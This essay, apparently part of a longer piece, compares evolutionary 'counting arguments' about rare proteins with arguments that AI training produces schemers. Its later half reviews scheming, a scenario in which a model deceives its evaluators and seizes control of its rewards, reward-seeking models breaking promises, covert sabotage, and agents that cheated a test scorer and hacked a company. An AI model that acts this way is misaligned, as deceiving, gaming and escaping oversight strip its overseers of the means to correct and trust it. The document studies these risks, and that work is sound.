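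Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that the theory can't be tested. They argue that if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, no present observation could count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite six present observations in the supplement, including Claude models that blackmailed someone in a test or cheated on coding tasks, and say these are what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are distinctly human, so the list supports the opposite conclusion. That reply is hard to reconcile with their complaint, because if the theory were compatible with every observation, no evidence could support its opposite. The better criticism is that "alien drives" is too vague to predict which kinds of bad behaviour will occur.

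The two sides also disagree about how much developers can learn before AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment has to work the first time an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that testing weaker systems can't guarantee this. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages. They compare AIs at these stages to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They think developers could watch for and correct problems in these systems, as they have with successive chatbots.

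Some readers defended the book's method in the comments. One argued that a logical argument can be a reason for concern even without experiments, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. If people can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a more capable AI might think of it too. This shows that deception is possible, but not that most goals would lead to it.

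Another reader thought the argument about alien preferences was a distraction, because humans want many different things and a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be disastrous. If that is right, AI systems could have recognisably human motives, as Barnett and colleagues claim, and still be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares then wouldn't need to show that most possible goals are alien.

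## How does natural selection find rare targets?

Opponents of evolution have long used a counting argument of their own. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and most possible chains do nothing useful. One of the chains in haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, is 146 amino acids long. There are 20¹⁴⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁰, possible chains of that length, so nobody could expect to find this one by picking at random. Opponents conclude that evolution couldn't have found it either.

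*How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) gives the general calculation. If one sequence in 10ᴮ works and there have been 10ᴬ attempts, the expected number of successes is 10ᴬ⁻ᴮ. Stephen Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design, puts B at 164 for a protein of 150 amino acids. He starts from an estimate that 1 in 10⁷⁴ sequences work. He then multiplies the 10⁷⁴ by about 10⁴⁵ because the links between the amino acids must all be of the right type, and by about 10⁴⁵ again because the amino acids must all have the right one of two mirror-image forms. He puts A at 140 by counting all the interactions there could have been if every particle in the observable universe had interacted as fast as physics allows since the Big Bang. The expected number of successes is then 10⁻²⁴.

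This calculation depends on the sampling premise, because it treats every attempt as a fresh random draw. Gyges compares it to concluding that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Mutations are random in the sense that they don't tend to be improvements. But organisms with harmful mutations leave fewer descendants, so each new round of mutations starts from sequences that already work. Gyges thinks the argument that most possible AIs would kill everyone has the same logic, with dangerous AIs in place of useless proteins.

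### One letter at a time

The biologist Frank Salisbury raised the problem of rarity in 1969. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith (1970) answered him in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, using a word game. Players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word. For example, WORD becomes WORE, then GORE, then GONE, then GENE. There are 456,976 strings of four letters, but only 100 of them differ from WORD by one letter, so a player never has to search the whole set.

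In the analogy, words stand for working proteins and letters for amino acids. Every step must be a real word because selection usually eliminates a useless protein before a second mutation can rescue it. Evolution will therefore rarely produce an improvement that requires two amino acid changes if either change alone would ruin the protein.

Maynard Smith also gave a condition for such ladders to exist. Working proteins form a connected network, he wrote, if *fN* is greater than 1, where *N* is the number of sequences one change away from a working protein and *f* is the fraction of them that are at least as good in some environment. A protein with 100 amino acids has 1,900 such neighbours (19 alternatives at each position), but because of the genetic code, a single mutation can reach only about 1,000 of them. So about one neighbour in 1,000 has to work. The fraction of *all* sequences that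 work can be far smaller, because a neighbour of a working protein is much more likely to work than a random sequence.

The condition isn't quite enough. Suppose that one position in a protein can hold any amino acid but that changing any other position destroys the protein. Ignoring the limits of the genetic code, the protein has 19 working neighbours, but the whole network contains only 20 sequences. Maynard Smith recognised that some proteins might be in small, isolated networks like this, and thought that most eight-letter English words are. Evolution therefore depends on how working sequences are arranged, which a count of them doesn't show. There is good evidence that many lie close together. Gyges notes that the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96 per cent similar, so modifying one to get the other is fairly easy.

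### Keeping partial matches

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a computer program he wrote to show how much difference selection makes. The program's target is a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. The 26 letters and a space can form 27²⁸ strings of that length, or about 10⁴⁰. Dawkins calculated that a computer typing random strings would need about 10³⁰ years to produce the line.

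His program starts with a random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target and repeats the process with it. In three runs it reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour, and a faster version of the program took 11 seconds.

The program is fast because it gives credit for each correct character. If you could check every character separately, you would need at most 27 × 28 = 756 guesses. If the program gave credit only for the complete line, all the copies would tie until one of them matched it, and the program would do no better than random typing.

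Dawkins calls the program misleading because it compares each string with a distant target, and evolution has no such target. Selection favours whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce now. The program also makes the task easier than it often is in nature. Every correct letter brings the string closer to the target, whatever the other letters are, so the program can never get stuck at a wrong string that no single change would improve. Dawkins later wrote a second program without a target, in which nine "genes" control how a drawing branches. But a person chose which drawing to breed from, which made the process closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

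### How rare are working proteins?

Biologists have tried to measure the rarity that the anti-evolution argument relies on, and their results differ enormously.

One method is to make random proteins and see whether any work. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made about 6 trillion proteins, each with 80 random amino acids. They attached each protein to the RNA molecule that encoded it, so they could copy the successful ones. They then selected proteins that stuck to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, and repeated the process. They found four new ATP-binding proteins and estimated that about 1 in 10¹¹ random sequences bind ATP. At that rate the original collection would have contained about 60, so the procedure must have missed most of them.

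*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem 2001) points out that the attached RNA seems to have helped the early proteins bind ATP. Proteins without this help may therefore succeed less often. But after further mutation and selection, at least one of the proteins bound ATP tightly on its own.

The other method is to start with a natural protein and test how much change it tolerates. Douglas Axe did this in 2004 with an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin and related antibiotics. *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), a critical post on the blog The Panda's Thumb, explains the experiment. Axe worked on a part of the enzyme with 153 amino acids and began by making a weakened version of it. He then randomised four groups of ten amino acids, keeping the general pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling ones, and counted how many bacteria survived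 a low dose of antibiotic. About 3 variants in 10,000 worked in two of the groups and about 1 in 100,000 in another, and he found none that worked in the fourth.

Axe worked out that these results correspond to an average chance of about 0.38 per position. Raising 0.38 to the power of 153 gives about 1 in 10⁶⁴ for sequences with the right general pattern. After allowing for how rare suitable patterns are, and for other structures that could perform the same function, he concluded that as few as 1 in 10⁷⁷ sequences might perform a given function. Small errors have a huge effect on this calculation. If the average chance were 0.5 instead of 0.38, the 1 in 10⁶⁴ figure would be about 1 in 10⁴⁶.

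The gap between 10¹¹ and 10⁷⁷ exists partly because sticking to ATP is easier than breaking a particular chemical bond, and because Axe's protein was almost twice as long. Keefe and Szostak also accepted any sequence that worked, however unfamiliar, whereas Axe extrapolated from variants of a single enzyme. Even this kind of extrapolation gives very different answers for proteins of similar length. The Panda's Thumb cites estimates of 1 in 10²⁴ for an enzyme with 93 amino acids and 1 in 10⁶³ for a different kind of protein with 92.

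Axe's use of a weakened enzyme is the main point of dispute. He chose it because the natural enzyme is robust enough to hide the effects of many changes. The Panda's Thumb objects that he picked a version that was unusually easy to break, so his results are weak evidence about normal enzymes. Miller (2025), who works at Axe's former institute, argues in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* that other experiments err in the opposite direction. He argues that proteins tolerate fewer new mutations as mutations accumulate, so experiments that stay close to a natural sequence make working proteins look too common. He also argues that proteins from random collections perform only very simple tasks.

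Miller may be right that complex enzymes are extremely rare, but that would not stop evolution from reaching them through a series of simpler proteins that worked. A random search would have no realistic chance of finding something as rare as Axe's figure suggests, since Miller estimates that at most about 10³⁸ gene variants have ever existed. He says that rarity figures help estimate how strongly working sequences must cluster for evolution to have such a series to follow.

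Natural selection needs something that already works to start from, and Maynard Smith treated the origin of the first working proteins as a separate problem. Higgs argues that the first useful molecules were probably short pieces of RNA, some of which can speed up chemical reactions. He estimates that about 1 in 10¹² or 10¹³ random RNA sequences can perform some simpler reactions, so a typical laboratory sample of 10¹⁵ sequences would contain between 100 and 1,000 of them. Chance could plausibly produce molecules like these, even though it could not produce haemoglobin.

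### Some forms arise more often than others

The anti-evolution argument also assumes that every form is equally likely to arise. This is false even for single amino acids. Of the 61 three-letter DNA sequences that specify an amino acid, six specify leucine and only one specifies methionine, so a sequence picked at random is six times as likely to specify leucine as methionine.

The physicist Ard Louis and colleagues have studied much stronger biases of this kind, including in models of how RNA folds. Most sequences fold into a small share of the possible shapes, and RNA molecules in nature tend to have these common shapes. Louis and colleagues also argue that simple and symmetrical forms tend to arise most often. If so, simple forms get a large share of the weight when every genetic sequence counts equally, but not when every form does. The dispute about schemers involved a similar choice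 between counting a network's settings and counting the functions they compute.

A less fit form can take over a population before a fitter one if mutations produce it much more often. Suppose form A gives 1 per cent more offspring and form B gives 10 per cent more, but mutations produce A 10,000 times as often. Even beneficial mutants usually die out by chance. In a large population, a single A mutant has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, and a single B mutant has about an 18 per cent chance. A is therefore more than 1,000 times as likely as B to take over first.

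Mutation can also make useful forms more common. Cells sometimes copy a stretch of DNA twice, which repeats part of a protein. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Novel Versus Known Three-Dimensional Structures from Random Sequences*, used software to predict which random proteins of about 120 amino acids would fold into a stable shape. According to the American Peptide Society's *Protein Space Illuminated* (2026), 17.2 per cent of proteins built by repeating a random sequence of ten amino acids were predicted to fold, compared with about one in a billion fully random proteins. These are mostly predictions, and a protein that folds doesn't necessarily do anything useful. But they suggest that ordinary mutations can make a stable protein more than 100 million times as likely before selection begins.

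### Selection finds what it rewards

Evolution therefore shows that a process can find something rare. However, natural selection produces working enzymes because they help organisms survive, and it would not produce just anything an onlooker might want.

Early RNA is a good example. Suppose some RNA molecules can copy others. A researcher studying the origin of life would want these copiers to flourish, but in a well-mixed pool, selection favours any molecule that gets copied, whether or not it copies others. Higgs explains that unless copying is perfect, molecules that take up the copiers' time without copying anything themselves will increase until the copiers die out.

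In a simulation by Higgs and colleagues, the result changed when molecules could copy only their neighbours on a grid. Copiers then tended to be next to other copiers, and they survived as long as no more than about 14 per cent of copies were faulty. The two versions had the same molecules and the same number of possible sequences, but differed in which molecules benefited from the copying.

Training also needs a path of partial successes, as Dawkins's program did. The learning algorithm DQN, for example, never got out of the first room in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Even if a particular goal would score well once a system had it, training can reach that goal only through small changes from an earlier version, each of which scores at least about as well as the last.

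### Do human desires show that training misses its target?

Natural selection has favoured reproductive success for as long as there have been living things, yet people don't want it above everything else. They use contraception, and they buy sweeteners that taste like sugar but have almost no calories. Very few men try to donate as much sperm as possible. Selection gave us desires for things like sex and sweet food because those desires led to more surviving children in our ancestors' environment. Today we can often satisfy them without having children.

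Yudkowsky and Soares use this history in their 2025 book as evidence that training won't give an AI the goal its developers intend. They argue that evolution, the only process known to have produced a general intelligence, produced a species whose desires differ from what selection favoured. The difference was hard to see until people had the technology to act on it. Biologists who know exactly what selection favoured still use contraception, so understanding the process hasn't removed the difference. An AI might likewise understand what its developers wanted and still want something else.

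This argument is better than counting possible goals because it describes what a real process did. But it relies on a single case, and it is debatable how poorly human desires match what evolution selected for. There are more than 8 billion people, so human desires have been compatible with a great deal of reproduction so far.

Critics such as Pope, who also criticised the counting argument for schemers, think evolution is a poor model of AI training. Natural selection acts on genes, which don't specify a person's desires in detail. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, most of which develop or change as a person grows and learns. Gradient-based training, the standard method for neural networks, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the system's score and adjusts them all accordingly. In this respect it is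 more like learning within one lifetime than like evolution, which is closer to choosing a learning method. A fairer question is then how often people come to value what their upbringing rewarded. They surely do sometimes, which is less alarming than the example of contraception.

Two other differences favour developers. Nobody oversaw human evolution, so nobody could respond when contraception separated sex from reproduction. Developers can test a system in new situations, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun, and retrain it if it fails. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them aim at it directly. Language models learn a lot about human wants from their training text, so training can at least build on a suitable concept.

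Using gradients to adjust every parameter makes training more efficient, but the adjustments still depend on how the system's behaviour scores, and goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training get the same scores. The ability to test and retrain is a stronger reason for optimism than gradients are, as long as a wrong goal affects behaviour in some situation that developers can create. Human evolution is therefore good evidence that selecting for one thing can produce an intelligent agent that wants another, but it provides little evidence of how often AI training will do so.

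## Can selection pressure replace counting?

Natural selection produced working proteins that a random search would almost certainly have missed. To predict what a selection process will produce, we therefore need to know how strongly it favours each possibility as well as how rare each one is. For an AI's goals, a simple formula combines the two:

odds after training = prior odds × selection factor

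A goal's prior odds are its odds against rival goals before we consider how well each would score in training. The selection factor is the amount by which training multiplies those odds. Suppose a harmless goal starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against, and training multiplies its odds by 1.1 at each of 100 steps. The selection factor is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so the goal ends up at about 14 to 1 in favour, a probability of 93 per cent.

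Much smaller advantages are enough if training is long. An advantage of 0.001 per cent at each of a million steps multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

This description is simplified, since training adjusts a single network instead of keeping a population of goals, and no goal is likely to have the same advantage at every step. But we can describe the result of any training process as a change in the odds, so a forecaster needs some estimate of both the starting odds and how much training changes them.

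### When two goals earn the same score

If two goals lead to identical behaviour throughout training, neither has an advantage at any step, so the selection factor is 1 however long training lasts and odds of 1,000 to 1 don't change. A schemer and a system that sincerely wants what its developers want could be in this position. Which of them training produces would then depend on something other than their scores, so arguments about scheming still depend partly on counting, even when they start from how training works.

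The prior odds of a schemer depend on how likely each goal is, as well as on how many goals there are. If 1,000 possible goals would make a model a schemer and only one is the intended goal, but the intended goal is 10,000 times as likely as each of the others, the odds are 10 to 1 against a schemer. Krakovna and Kramar assume that each goal is equally likely to be drawn, which leaves out such differences.

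Some evidence suggests that prior weight can matter a great deal. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that training sometimes gives roughly the same results as randomly initializing networks until one fits the training data. Where that is true, selection removes the networks that don't fit, and prior weight determines how likely each of the remaining networks is to result.

The extra reasoning that a schemer needs might lower its score, which would put the selection factor below 1. If the scores are equal, inductive bias can still break the tie, because the learning method might favour networks that need less reasoning. But training could also save space by giving a schemer a very simple goal, which would favour schemers.

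Carlsmith thinks this saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of its capacity to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each takes up at most a millionth of its capacity on average. A capable schemer also has to understand what its developers want, so it can't save even that much by having a different goal. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning is a bigger disadvantage than this saving is an advantage, but admits that it might also be too small to matter. If so, we can't say whether training would favour a schemer.

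### Two paths to a schemer

Carlsmith also describes two ways training could produce a schemer step by step. Both depend on when the model learns that it is in training and what its developers reward. Before then, it has no reason to fake good behaviour, so a bad goal will sometimes lower its score.

On one path, a model acquires a proxy goal because pursuing it tends to raise the model's score. The goal might be ambitious and extend beyond the current episode, such as learning as much as possible about the universe. Once the model understands its training, such a goal gives it a reason to scheme.

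How strongly selection favours the intended goal depends on how soon the model understands its training. Suppose the proxy goal starts at even odds with the intended goal, and its odds fall by 10 per cent at each step until the model understands its training, after which the two goals score equally. The proxy goal will end up with about a 0.5 per cent chance if that takes 50 steps, but a 37 per cent chance if it takes only five.

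Carlsmith thinks one of the weaker parts of this story is the assumption that the goal will be ambitious and long-term. Curiosity and power are useful in many episodes, but that doesn't mean training favours pursuing them after the episode ends. Developers could also design episodes in which pursuing them lowers the score. A model that doesn't yet understand its situation will pursue them anyway, and training will correct it.

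However, developers might not think of every dangerous proxy goal or know when the model starts to understand its training. A model that has learned to predict huge amounts of text may already know most of what it needs for that. Developers also give models some long-term concerns on purpose. For example, they want a harmless model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for decades.

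The other path starts with a model that already understands its training but has a slightly wrong goal. Suppose developers reward it for collecting gold coins, and it wants round gold things, only some of which are coins. Training could raise its score by correcting the goal, or by removing the goal's time limit so that the model wants as many round gold things as possible over all time. In the second case, the model would have a reason to scheme. Many other changes would also produce a schemer, so Carlsmith worries that one of them will be the easiest change for training to make.

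He compares this to finding the nearest restaurant in an area with 100 Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones. If they are scattered independently, there is a 91 per cent chance (100/110) that the nearest one is Chinese. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, the nearest is probably Mexican. Schemers' goals might be clustered like this. A model that cares only about the current episode can't become a schemer unless it starts to care about what happens afterwards. If that change is difficult, every schemer's goal is far away, no matter how many there are.

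The intended goal may also be closer because earlier training has been pushing the model towards it. For example, a model that already pursues round gold things needs only a small change to pursue coins. If the model's goal is a collection of habits and impulses that developed to deal with the current episode, redirecting all of them towards the distant future could take a lot of work.

Training may also fail to produce scheming gradually, because a model only halfway to scheming may score no better than before. Carlsmith calls this a relatively strong objection, but he doesn't rule out a gradual route in a network with so many parameters. He still finds both paths worrying.

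Scheming might not achieve its purpose, which in the usual story is to stop training from changing the model's goal. Once the model behaves exactly like every other schemer, training doesn't favour its goal over theirs. The selection factor between these goals is 1, so the model could drift from one to another without affecting its score. Carlsmith credits this objection to Grace. A model that expects this drift has less reason to scheme.

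### When deception earns more than honesty

In the arguments so far, an honest system could score at least as well as a schemer. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, argues that honesty will sometimes score worse. Cotra imagines that a company called Magma uses human feedback to train a model, Alex, on a wide variety of tasks. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s instead, Alex would probably have scored better by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Magma's evaluators will have blind spots too, so Alex does best by "playing the training game", which means trying to look as good as possible to its evaluators and deceiving them when that earns more reward.

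Selection can favour deception even if deception rarely helps. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent advantage in one episode in 1,000 and makes no difference in the others. Over a million episodes, this would multiply the odds of a deceptive strategy by more than 10⁴¹. But if evaluators also catch Alex twice as often as it succeeds, and each failure lowers those odds by the same factor as a success raises them, training would favour honesty by just as much. Cotra expects Alex to understand people well enough to judge when it can get away with deception. Punishing the attempts that Magma catches would then teach Alex to be more patient.

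Next, Magma releases many copies of Alex, which do research faster than people can follow. If Alex wants reward, it could eventually get the most by taking control of whatever determines its rewards. This part of the argument relies on the claim that training directly favoured reward-seeking, so it doesn't need to count goals.

Cotra thinks that Alex would probably try to take over even if it wanted something else, since it could pursue most goals better without humans in control. This part of the argument depends on how likely different goals are. Even a benevolent Alex would have had to play the training game, so many other goals would have led to the same behaviour in the lab. Cotra accepts that a desire to help people is more likely than a desire for paperclips, because helping people would have raised Alex's score early in training, but so would finishing tasks quickly. Which of these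 desires grows into an ambitious goal probably depends on the biases of the learning method, and Cotra doubts that it will have the biases we need.

The weakest step is the inference that rewarding deception would produce a system that seeks reward wherever it can. Training might instead teach Alex narrow habits, such as flattering evaluators and agreeing with their politics. These habits would make Alex less trustworthy but wouldn't give it a reason to seize a data centre.

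Cotra's conclusion is also conditional. She argues that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, if this kind of training is enough to make models that advance science on their own, and if companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She finds the assumption about training plausible, but makes the other two to show what would happen without further precautions, not because she is sure they are true.

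### Competition between AI systems

Selection can also act on finished systems when companies decide which ones to use and copy. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three because companies will adapt them to different tasks, base new versions on old ones, and copy the most successful.

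Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning systems that behave in ways that help them spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a competitor tells its AI not to get *caught* breaking the law. The competitor's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that gives it an advantage. If such systems start as one in 1,000 and gain 1 per cent on the others in each generation, they will outnumber the others by about 21 to 1 after 1,000 generations. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could become very short, so this might not take long.

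This argument could work even if most possible goals weren't selfish and almost every developer built well-behaved systems, as long as the exceptions spread faster. But customers, courts and regulators affect what spreads. If they reduced the ratio of law-breaking systems to others by 1 per cent per generation, law-breaking systems would eventually almost disappear. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that could help a system spread, and how much each helps depends on how well users can tell them apart. He also acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

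Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. By his definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job is often behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't intend to. An AI could be selfish in this sense without deceiving anyone or seeking power over people. To show that competition will produce dangerous systems, he therefore needs the further claim that deception and power-seeking help a system spread.

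### Different motives behind the same behaviour

In late 2025, Alex Mallen and colleagues proposed the "behavioral selection model" for working out what could be driving an AI's behaviour if training selected it. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, recommends looking for "cognitive patterns" that cause themselves to be selected. A cognitive pattern is a part of a system's thinking that chooses its actions, and it survives if those actions lead training to keep it. The post identifies three main candidates.

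| Type of motive | Why it does well in training | What it could lead to after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It aims for reward, or for influence after training, for its own sake | New ways of getting reward, possibly including manipulation |
| Schemer | It aims for influence as a means to some other long-term goal | Disabling oversight and trying to take power |
| Kludge | It aims for a mixture of things that tended to earn reward, such as pleasing the user | Similar habits, but probably no skilled pursuit of unprecedented strategies |

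If there is one best way to behave in training, the ideal version of each type will behave that way, so the selection factor between them is 1. The model helps us work out which motives could survive training and how dangerous each would be, but we need prior odds and inductive bias to say which one is likely.

The follow-up also acknowledges that its model leaves out reflection. A system that thinks carefully about what it wants may change its mind, and the follow-up suggests this could be the main influence on AI motives. It adds that much of what people want comes from culture, not from selection among our ancestors. AI systems that remember more and communicate better could similarly change one another's motives after release.

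In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many different characters as it learns to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, the prior odds for a chatbot's goals depend on the characters the model has learned. A character with recognisably human motives could have much higher prior odds than one that wants only paperclips, even though countless possible goals are as strange as making paperclips.

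That wouldn't necessarily make the assistant safe, because people also write about liars and AI systems that rebel. But it would give developers a way to change the prior odds. Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive portrayals of AI to the training data.

### Tests of what models have learned to want

Researchers can sometimes tell apart motives that look the same in training by changing what a model believes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about the grader, which decides how much reward a model gets. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task, and in another it rewarded honesty. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

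One of the models was a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run that focused on capabilities. It broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. Its written reasoning often showed that it was choosing based on what the grader rewarded.

A model that valued honesty for its own sake, or one that had only fixed habits, should have behaved much the same in both cases. The result supports Cotra's claim that training can produce reward-seeking, and suggests that this version of o3 was at least partly a fitness-seeker. It doesn't rule out a schemer, which would also do what the grader rewards if it thought it was still in training. To tell a schemer from a fitness-seeker, researchers would need a test in which getting more reward now meant having less influence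 later.

Højmark and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training proceeds. No one could have predicted this by counting possible goals, because the same goals are possible at the start and end of training.

Developers might try to fix the problem by including such tests in training and rewarding models that keep their promises. But a reward-seeker that had learned what the grader now rewards would again score as well as a model that valued honesty.

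An earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, shows how much training can change behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), they trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to consider written principles against deception before acting. They then tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini and from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3, which reduced o3's odds of a covert action by a factor of about 37.

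Some of this improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. They mentioned this more often after the training, and the researchers found that such awareness itself reduced covert actions. The study is therefore good evidence that training can change behaviour in tests, but weaker evidence that it changed the models' motives. The result is consistent with both the hopeful view that developers can train deception away and Cotra's warning that a model might learn to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. Counting possible goals wouldn't have helped anyone predict the original rate of 13 per cent or how far it would fall.

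*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation with METR, which evaluates AI systems, into the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It found that the agents put much of their effort into tricking the scorer of a test they were taking. This fits a fitness-seeker, or a kludge that includes a habit of cheating. A schemer might also cheat to get a good score, but attacking another company would be a risky way to do it, because developers who noticed would probably retrain the model or shut it down.
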